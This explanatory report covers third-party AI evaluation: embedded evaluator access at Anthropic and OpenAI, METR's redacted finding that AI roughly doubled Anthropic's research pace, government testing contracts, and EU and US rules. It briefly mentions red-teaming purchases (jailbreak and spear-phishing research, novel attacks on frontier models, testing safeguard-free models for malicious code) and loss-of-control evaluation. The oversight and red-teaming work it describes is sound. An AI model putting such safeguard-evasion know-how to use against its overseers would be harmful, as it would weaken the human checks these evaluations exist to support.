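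| Access | Comparable to an employee's, details unsettled | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitors and staff | Model internals | Samples and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, chains of thought and selected tests |
| Payment | Anthropic pays directly | No fee, by METR's policy | Unclear; Apollo's policy is to charge market value | Unclear | No fee, by METR's policy | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
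| Publication | Unclear | METR publishes, with no veto | Two reports | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Unclear | Anthropic may require it | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings | Unclear | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Appeal | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then the board committee |

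Transluce has the clearest right of appeal. It first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can raise the matter with the Committee directly. Transluce describes the Committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation's board. An appeal to a regulator or an outside arbitrator would give the evaluator more protection.

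Transluce will also record its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. If every embedded evaluator did this, readers could compare the agreements without piecing them together from blog posts and news reports.

All six agreements are with Anthropic or OpenAI, although Amodei had called on every frontier developer to take part. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not Microsoft or SpaceXAI, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. These pilots can involve deep access, but they end when the assessment does, whereas Amodei proposed that evaluators stay.

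### Did OpenAI deliver "employee-like" access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo's conversations are restricted too. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly has good reason not to try. Von Arx argues more broadly that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who sees only the documents it requested may never learn that a more important one exists.

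Transluce's own announcement supports the critics. In it, Transluce says that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz concludes the same about the whole programme. He still welcomes the pilots, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for worthwhile investigations.

OpenAI defends the limits partly by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns with other companies. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter to key safety claims. OpenAI also points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

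Security is another good reason for caution, because any outsider with access to an unreleased model could be targeted by thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A developer might reasonably respond to such incidents by requiring evaluators to work on its premises and devices, as OpenAI does with Transluce.

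Even so, the pilots do not match what Altman promised. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards, yet it promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Security concerns can justify company laptops and background checks, but they are a weaker reason to require advance approval before an employee can speak to an evaluator who is already on site and bound to secrecy.

Narrow access can still produce good evidence. METR may learn more from thorough records of one training run than from a staff badge and thousands of unsorted documents. But somebody has to choose the run, and METR's assignment would not cover a serious problem elsewhere in the company. Critics and OpenAI could settle part of their dispute in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access.

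### What METR found at Anthropic

The most substantial result of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the speedup becomes large enough, models could improve faster than people can oversee them.

METR's work with Anthropic began on August 12, before Amodei's pledge, and lasted 11 weeks. METR committed staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Under its usual terms, it received no payment but got free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Its access was unusually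 deep, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with clear goals and answers that are easy to check. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

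Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. An acceleration of 1.3 would be noticeable, but one of 3 would leave regulators far less time to respond.

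METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from speeding up further over the next year.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report, from August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low. But it also said that it might plausibly have passed two overall, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of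 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been literally true, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the line. An outside tester using an ordinary interface could not have noticed this.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed the safety conclusion in the same August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. However, it publicly disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold for automated research, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

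### The redacted evidence

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than news reports of "certain" sensitive redactions suggested. Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that its report was redacted. The report describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some descriptions are vague because precise ones would have revealed the redacted information. This is still much better than silent redaction, which would have left readers thinking they had seen METR's full case.

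Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that evaluators' access leads to useful results. METR had access, and its readers received a summary of how it interpreted the evidence. They know who did the work and what METR concluded, but they often cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

According to METR, much of the missing material also had several plausible readings, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. If the evidence had been clear, a short statement from a trustworthy evaluator might have been enough. Because it was ambiguous, a second team of experts could reach a different conclusion from the same data, which is a strong reason to let one examine it.

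In November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The two reasons are hard to separate, because keeping a training method from competitors might slow a dangerous race and would also protect Anthropic's business.

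Anthropic declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, so Members of Parliament who want to regulate AI research have only the redacted version available to everyone else. One improvement would be to let a government body that already handles developers' secrets, such as AISI, examine the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. In its letter, Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and says it is still assessing the trade-off.

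## What do governments buy from evaluators?

Governments take part in this market as testers, customers and funders of research. The UK's AISI does all three. Its staff test models, it hires firms to build tests, and it gives grants to researchers. Government contracts give private evaluators income, but free government testing may give developers less reason to hire them.

### Government staff as testers

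CAISI, the American testing body, gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

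The 2026 agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and research their capabilities and security. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. These versions help CAISI find out whether a model that normally refuses to write malicious code is able to write it.

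CAISI's agreements with developers are research agreements, and neither side appears to pay the other. The developer gets a government evaluation, and CAISI gets access to a model it could not otherwise see. The arrangement doesn't necessarily create work for private evaluators.

Contractors such as Booz Allen could still sell evaluations to defence agencies, but those agencies often need to know how software performs in their own work. An agency choosing software to summarise intelligence reports is a deployer, like the bank that wanted to use Heron, and needs to know whether the software makes mistakes on the agency's documents. Testing for this is much closer to ordinary government contracting than to METR's work on loss of control.

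### What AISI has bought

AISI's purchases are easier to trace than developers' because the British government publishes contract notices. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, issues most of them. Between July 2023 and December 2025, AISI and its predecessor awarded at least 26 contracts to 16 suppliers, worth about £22.6 million including extensions. That is roughly £9 million a year, or about a seventh of AISI's annual budget.

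The first purchase came before AISI was set up. In July 2023, the government's AI Foundation Model Taskforce hired the security firm Trail of Bits for four weeks to develop tests of hacking ability, according to Contracts Finder (2023), a government procurement site.

At first, AISI often hired suppliers without a competition. In September 2023, DSIT justified a contract with Faculty, the AI firm that Accenture later agreed to buy, by stating that only Faculty could provide the services. DSIT gave the same reason in early 2024 for hiring Trail of Bits, FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific and the non-profit Rethink Priorities. FutureHouse built biology tests for models that can use software tools. DSIT hired Gryphon Scientific under *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024), and Rethink Priorities wrote sets of test tasks under *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')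 to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024).

The claim that only one supplier was suitable is more plausible for specialised biology than for general safety research. But AISI was also in a hurry, which gave it another reason to avoid the delay of a competition.

Competition soon increased. In July 2024, Deloitte won a contract to write chemistry and biology benchmarks against three other bidders, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). A year later, 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid to become AISI's partner for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous AI. Rethink Priorities won the contract, which DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) values at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. Some of the losing bidders may have been poorly qualified, but AISI could no longer say that only one organisation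 did this kind of work.

| Supplier | Award dates and values | What AISI or its predecessor bought |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | July 2023, £164,700; September 2023, £88,000; September 2023, £406,100; January 2024, £255,600 | Tests of hacking ability, then of guardrails |
| Faculty | September 2023, £487,325; January 2024, £1,054,475; October 2024, £298,630 | Safety research, including on jailbreaks and spear-phishing; a survey of ways around safeguards |
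| Pattern Labs | January 2024, £293,151 after an extension; September 2024, £459,875; September 2024, £459,000 | Hacking tests, research on safeguards, advice |
| Gray Swan | January 2024, £128,770; June 2024, £440,000 | Tests of hacking ability and of safeguards |
| FutureHouse | January 2024, £235,084 | Biology tests for models with tools |
| Gryphon Scientific | January 2024, £392,487 after an extension | Analysis and research |
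| Turing Innovations | January 2024, £160,750 after an extension | Red-teaming with human experts |
| Rethink Priorities | February 2024, £155,012; December 2024, £545,000; July 2025, £5,000,000 | Sets of test tasks, hacking exercises, then a broad research partnership |
| Deloitte | July 2024, £400,000 | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks |
| Smarter Society | October 2024, £2,300,000 | Administration of a fund for outside evaluations |
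| Capgemini | December 2024, £1,875,000 | A "Strategic Business Partner" to support work with the AI market |
| SpecOps | January 2025, £999,600 | Simulated company networks for hacking tests |
| Hack The Box | Date unclear, £590,500 | Simulated infrastructure networks for hacking tests |
| Prolific | August 2025, £5,000,000 | Participants for studies, and a platform |
| SaferAI | October 2025, £63,543 | A review of AISI's own risk assessment methods |
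| RAND Europe | December 2025, £348,959 | Ways to monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure |

The contracts with Rethink Priorities and Prolific, at £5 million each, make up 44% of the total. Prolific recruits people for online studies and is not an evaluator like METR. DSIT (2025) asked it to find participants for about 20 "human uplift" studies, which test how much AI helps people with a task. These studies average 200 participants working for about four hours each, or some 16,000 hours in total. AISI also planned 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants and the largest with up to 25,000.

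DSIT based 70% of the score for the research partnership on quality and 20% on price, but for the contract to recruit participants it listed price as the only criterion. Choosing on price makes sense if several companies can recruit similar volunteers, but it also means that one of AISI's largest contracts did little to reward expertise in evaluation.

Another £4.2 million went to two intermediaries, Smarter Society and Capgemini. Smarter Society administered a fund through which AISI wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations, according to DSIT (2025). The notice describes the contract as administrative, so it is unclear how much of the money reached people who build tests. In the notice for Capgemini's contract, DSIT said AISI was trying to stimulate the market for safety research, so AISI wanted more suppliers as well as more tests.

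### A specification for a hacking test

The SpecOps contract shows what AISI asks for in detail. It wanted a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which people or AI agents can practise attacks safely. The network had to resemble a large company's closely enough that an agent would need to carry out a whole attack, from beginning to end. DSIT (2025) asked for five things:

- **The environment:** a specification for a complex network that works with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations.
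- **Tasks:** things for a model to attempt inside the network, such as steps in an attack.
- **Solutions:** a working solver for each task, to prove that it can be done.
- **A grader:** software that records how far the model got.
- **Human baselines:** results from people, and estimates of the expertise each task requires.

The solver shows that a task can be completed, which matters because a model might fail simply because the task is broken. The baselines let AISI explain a score in terms officials can use. A minister would learn more from hearing that the six tasks a model completed normally require a professional with five years' experience than from hearing only that it completed six tasks.

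None of the five items requires SpecOps to test a frontier model or report on its risks. DSIT said the supplier did not have to build an agent, and told it not to try the tasks on any model whose use is logged. A developer with those logs could learn the tasks or even train on them, which would spoil the test.

The specification also requires little new science. Security trainers used cyber ranges long before AI agents could attack them, and human baselines are a standard part of good test design. The difficult part is the engineering work of building a realistic network, making every task solvable and grading partial success automatically. SpecOps had to supply new material under a contract that ran for only seven weeks.

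AISI ordered a similar range for critical national infrastructure from Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company (DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations*). Some of its other orders are more routine. In 2024, it issued a tender worth an estimated £950,000 for help calibrating automated graders and running uplift studies (DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). A 2025 contract covers expanding a set of chemistry tests (DSIT's *AISI ChemBio*, 2025).

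AISI has also bought original research. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, won two contracts on the same day in September 2024. In one, DSIT (2024) asked for novel attacks on frontier models, defences against those attacks, and experiments to test both. The company's research team was to meet an AISI researcher every week and agree the details as the work went on. Such research is much harder to specify in advance than a cyber range, because nobody can promise to discover a new attack by a certain date.

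Under the other contract, DSIT (2024) asked Pattern Labs for a plan for a comprehensive set of hacking tests and a written argument that the set was comprehensive. That argument carries most of the intellectual risk, because if Pattern Labs left out a dangerous skill, AISI could run every test correctly and still miss it.

AISI mostly hires outsiders to build tests that its own staff can run, whereas developers hire them to run tests. Suppliers can build tests without access to unreleased models, so firms that developers do not yet trust can still enter the market.

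### Grants and measurement science

With a contract, AISI decides what it needs and a supplier delivers it. Grants leave more of the thinking to researchers. Under the AISI Challenge Fund, experts around the world could apply for grants to work on gaps in AISI's priority research areas. DSIT (2025) lists the grants at £50,000 to £200,000 each, so the largest would exceed the value of AISI's first contract with Gray Swan.

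Grants can support work that no developer would order, such as research showing that a popular type of test is unreliable. But they fund individual projects, so a small organisation still has to find money for its lawyers, security and staff between them. If it wants to grow, the contracts AISI awards may suit it better.

The UK government has committed more money to a Centre for AI Measurement than to any single AISI contract. In January 2026, it chose the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, to run the centre under a contract worth £10.5 million before tax (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The centre's work includes helping companies develop and validate AI assurance products. This could help hundreds of assurance firms, though mainly in the larger market that serves AI deployers. The government also has a separate fund for innovation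 in assurance.

### The European tender

In July 2025, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened a €9.08 million tender. It sought technical help in enforcing the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on developers. The Digital Europe Programme provided the money, and bids were due on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

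The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the tender had six lots, or separate contracts. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, much less than either of AISI's two largest contracts.

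According to the notice for the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the contractor should start with workshops on how harm might happen. The contractor and the AI Office should then use the workshops to produce scenarios and thresholds. Participants in a workshop on biological weapons might conclude, for instance, that the hardest step for a novice is growing a virus in a laboratory. The contractor would then design tests around that step and propose a score at which the AI Office should worry. The contractor must also build new evaluation tools and adapt existing ones for the AI Office to use.

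This work mixes research and service more evenly than the SpecOps contract does. It includes research, such as deciding which scenarios matter, and services, such as installing an existing benchmark. The thresholds may be the most valuable item, because even with an excellent test, the AI Office might not know which score justifies action against a developer.

The tender notices were published before the contracts were awarded, so they don't list the winners. METR has a small contract with the AI Office covering loss of control, which is also the subject of one lot in the tender. METR could use this work to learn what a regulator needs, but the Commission will keep the new tools private. This secrecy stops developers from training on the tests, but it also limits what a contractor can sell to its next customer.

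### Singapore's matchmaking

Singapore has tried to create customers for evaluators instead of becoming their main customer. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that already used generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the testers worked on real applications.

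Evaluators can test AI systems for deployers, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' records. A general benchmark might show that the underlying model is good at medicine, but the hospital needs to know whether its own system leaves out allergies. The hospital and the evaluator have to agree on which mistakes are serious and which records to test on. The evaluator can then offer a similar service to other hospitals.

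Singapore's government said in MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* that it expected the pilot to grow local and international markets for third-party assurance. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* summary lists laying the foundations for a "viable assurance market" among the pilot's targets. In July 2025, Singapore opened a follow-up programme that connects deployers with evaluators from different countries and uses shared benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*.

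Matching deployers with testers costs a government little, and it helps deployers that have never bought an AI test and don't know whom to ask. Seventeen organisations agreed to take part in a high-profile national pilot, but this doesn't prove that deployers will pay for tests, because those that took part were probably more willing than most. A better measure of success would be how many of them bought another test at full price.

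### How public contracts help private firms

Several of AISI's suppliers won larger contracts after a small first one. Rethink Priorities' contracts grew from £155,012 to £545,000 and then £5 million in less than 18 months. Gray Swan's second contract was worth more than three times its first. The first contract had prepared Gray Swan for the second, in which DSIT (2024) asked it to build on its existing work.

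A government contract can also help a firm win private customers. A public notice confirms that AISI hired the firm, for what work and at what price, whereas a deal with a developer may be confidential. Faculty had already won AISI contracts when Accenture agreed to buy it and when Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedding partner. Those contracts may have helped, though Faculty's work for OpenAI and Anthropic would have impressed a buyer at least as much.

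A firm's right to reuse its work depends on the contract. Under an order form for one of Faculty's projects, AISI owns the intellectual property and gives Faculty a permanent licence to use it. Faculty must tell AISI before reusing anything, and AISI can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. These terms are more generous to a supplier than the Commission's plan for private tools. Faculty could develop a method for AISI and later offer it to a developer, unless AISI thought this would expose its tests.

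Sensitive work also gives suppliers a reason to improve their security. DSIT's published copy of the order form for a six-month contract that began in January 2026 is marked "Official-Sensitive", a label the British government uses for information that needs extra protection. A small evaluator that sets up secure computers and staff checks for one such contract can reuse them when a developer offers it an unreleased model.

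The income has not been steady. Trail of Bits had one contract that lasted two weeks. Gryphon Scientific's ran for about seven weeks before DSIT's notice of a variation (2024) extended it by four more. The contracts with Smarter Society, Capgemini and Faculty from late 2024 all ended on March 31, 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. A firm can hire freelancers for work like this, but hiring a permanent team of researchers would be rash.

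As a partial remedy, AISI has planned a framework agreement with several suppliers of frontier AI research, described in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*. Buyers can usually order through such a framework faster than they can run a new competition. However, a place on a framework seldom guarantees orders, so a supplier might pay to qualify and then wait for work.

For one networking day, AISI invited firms that could research new ways to reduce AI risks and excluded those offering to install AI systems or sell licences. This helps keep its spending within the smaller market for frontier evaluation, although large consultancies such as Capgemini and Deloitte have also won contracts.

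### How governments compete with private evaluators

A developer that can have AISI test its model for free may see less need to pay a private firm for a similar test. Government testers can also draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, which a start-up cannot match. If AISI finds that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, the developer is likely to take the warning seriously even if it paid nothing for the test.

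Free government testing has not driven out private evaluators so far. OpenAI, for example, still used Irregular alongside AISI and CAISI for GPT-5.5's hacking tests. A private evaluator can plan its work around the developer's questions and release date, while a government body sets its own priorities and may not be allowed to publish its findings.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, helped design AISI's hacking tests, and it has since tested models for a developer whose products AISI also examines. Both benefit from its experience, but they have to trust it not to reveal AISI's secret tests or the developer's secret models. As more suppliers work for both AISI and developers, AISI may need rules on which staff can move between projects.

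Competition for staff may do more harm than free tests do, because the field is small and AISI is one of its largest employers. METR and Apollo cannot hire an experienced researcher who has joined AISI. Researchers can also move the other way and take their knowledge of government testing with them. But a grant or a contract cannot quickly produce more people who know how to design a good test.

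## Which laws, expected laws and insurance terms lead companies to buy assurance?

Governments also create work for evaluators by regulating companies. By December 2026, a few rules required companies to use an outside assessor. Others only required them to manage their risks or describe their testing, and several had not taken effect. Companies sometimes buy assurance before a rule applies to them, so evaluators can earn income from a law that is still a year or two away, and can lose that income if lawmakers delay the law.

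### Buying before the deadline

The EU's AI Act classifies software that judges whether a person is creditworthy as "high-risk", such as the loan-assessment product that a software company built on the model Heron. The Act originally gave makers of such software until August 2, 2026 to comply. They have to document how the system works, manage its risks, check the quality of its data and let people oversee it. If that takes the company a year, it needs to start by August 2025 to meet the original deadline.

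A company may also need outside help, which is scarce. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal and ethical skills with knowledge of a particular industry. A company that starts looking a month before the deadline may find that good specialists are unavailable.

Early testing can also help a company in court. If a rejected applicant sues, the company can show that it looked for discrimination and corrected what it found. But if the tests found discrimination and the company did nothing, the applicant's lawyers will want to use the results as evidence.

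Demand that comes from expected rather than current duties is called anticipated demand. It depends on managers believing the deadline will hold. If lawmakers postpone it, the software company can put off the work, but an assurance firm that hired staff for the rush still has to pay them. If lawmakers repeal the duty, the company's only remaining reasons to buy assurance are pressure from its customers and insurer and the fear of lawsuits.

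### Europe's postponed high-risk rules

Companies had known since autumn 2025 that the EU might delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, made the new dates law on July 27, 2026, only six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the Omnibus's most consequential change.

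The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or access to essential services, is now December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That is a 16-month delay for the loan software. The deadline for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.

Companies that prepared for the original deadline paid for their documents more than a year early and may have to pay again to update them, while those that ignored it have lost nothing so far. Managers who noticed this will probably be slower to buy assurance before December 2027. Amendments can also add work, though. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Omnibus also added new prohibited practices.

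The EU delayed the requirements so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Without those standards, assurance firms could sell only advice. The delay may therefore reduce their sales of advice in 2026 but help them sell better checks later.

Some of the lost sales may never come back. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design after the deadline. A company that launches a system before December 2027 and changes it little could therefore avoid most of the work. Systems that public authorities use fall under a separate rule.

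Even when the rules apply, many companies won't need an outside assessor. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring and lending software, the provider does this check itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards and chooses to do the check itself. For AI in a medical device or a machine, an outside body must take part if the product's own safety law requires one.

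The postponement therefore mostly affected sales of consulting, training and software. Compulsory outside assessment was always going to be a smaller business, concentrated in products and biometrics, and much of it is now not required until 2028.

### Europe's duty to use outside evaluators

The EU did not postpone its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate these models for "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act leaves open who does the testing, but the accompanying code of practice is much more specific.

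Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer must test a model internally for each systemic risk and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. Every signatory must consider at least four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The AI Office's tender also covered all four. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they will see.

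Those criteria don't cover who may pay the evaluator or whether it may own shares in the developer. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer".** The developer compares it with an earlier model that has already been through the full risk process or that was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
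- **No qualified evaluator is available.** The developer must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception should cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model but probably not a new flagship, since developers build flagships to score higher than their predecessors. The second could matter more because there are so few evaluators. If METR, Apollo and SecureBio all turned down a job, the developer might be able to release the model without them. The second exception also gives new evaluators an opportunity, because a developer would find it harder to claim that nobody qualified was available.

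The code also requires that evaluators get adequate access, information, time and computing power. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than many outside testers have had.

After releasing a model, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Evaluators that follow the developer's disclosure procedure can publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Free access helps researchers who already have funding, but it doesn't cover salaries.

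In a report to the AI Office, a developer must explain its choice of outside evaluator or justify not using one. This may discourage developers from hiring a friendly but unqualified firm, although the code doesn't require them to publish the full report.

Outside evaluation of a new flagship model is nearly compulsory for developers that sign the code. Signing is voluntary. Developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

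The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so there are few customers. If ten developers each released two flagship models a year and commissioned one outside evaluation of each model for each of the four risks, they would buy 80 evaluations a year. That is a lot of work for today's specialists but a tiny market compared with accountancy.

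Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the code's lead drafters had wanted 100.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer with a well-documented outside evaluation can submit it in response to such inquiries.

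The European Commission may also become a customer. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, includes a procedure for choosing independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Hiring them would be separate from its tender for technical help.

### American laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none, so SB 53 creates demand for outside evaluation only if developers would be embarrassed to report that.

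New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires developers to have safety protocols and report incidents, but not to hire an outside assessor. The state's governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold, according to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance products.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo compliance audits from January 2028. They have good reason to prepare in 2027, since no firm has years of experience auditing them. But an accountancy firm might check compliance well without being able to test a model for dangerous abilities.

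Some proposals would reward developers for using private verifiers instead of requiring them to do so. The best known is California's SB 813, a 2025 bill. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. A certified developer would then have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Under such a scheme, developers would pay for certification because it could save them money in court. A strong defence could create a lot of demand, but it would leave injured people without compensation if the verifier did poor work. Weakening the defence would make the public safer but certification harder to sell.

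The federal government has chosen to test models itself. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for assessing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms.

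The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies checks the NSA's work. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work for the defence department, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The reform could improve the assessments but would bring little or no income to METR, Apollo or Irregular.

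The framework therefore creates little direct demand for private evaluators. A developer could hire one to run a practice test before the government's, but the evaluator would have to guess what the government's test contained. Developers that signed the White House Accord have separately promised to use independent auditors or evaluators.

| Rule | Who it covers | Outside assessor | Status in December 2026 |
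|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Compulsory under the voluntary code, with two exceptions | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules, stand-alone systems | Mainly providers of systems for hiring, lending, education and similar uses | Optional for most; compulsory for some biometric systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
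| EU high-risk rules, AI in products | Makers of medical devices, machines and similar products | Compulsory if the product's own law requires one | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used one | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Optional | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
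| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compulsory | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
| Licensed verifiers, as in California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Optional, in return for legal protection | Proposal |
| US voluntary framework | Developers that volunteer | None; government agencies do the assessment | Order signed in June 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Compulsory every year | In force since 2023 |

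### What happened in New York City

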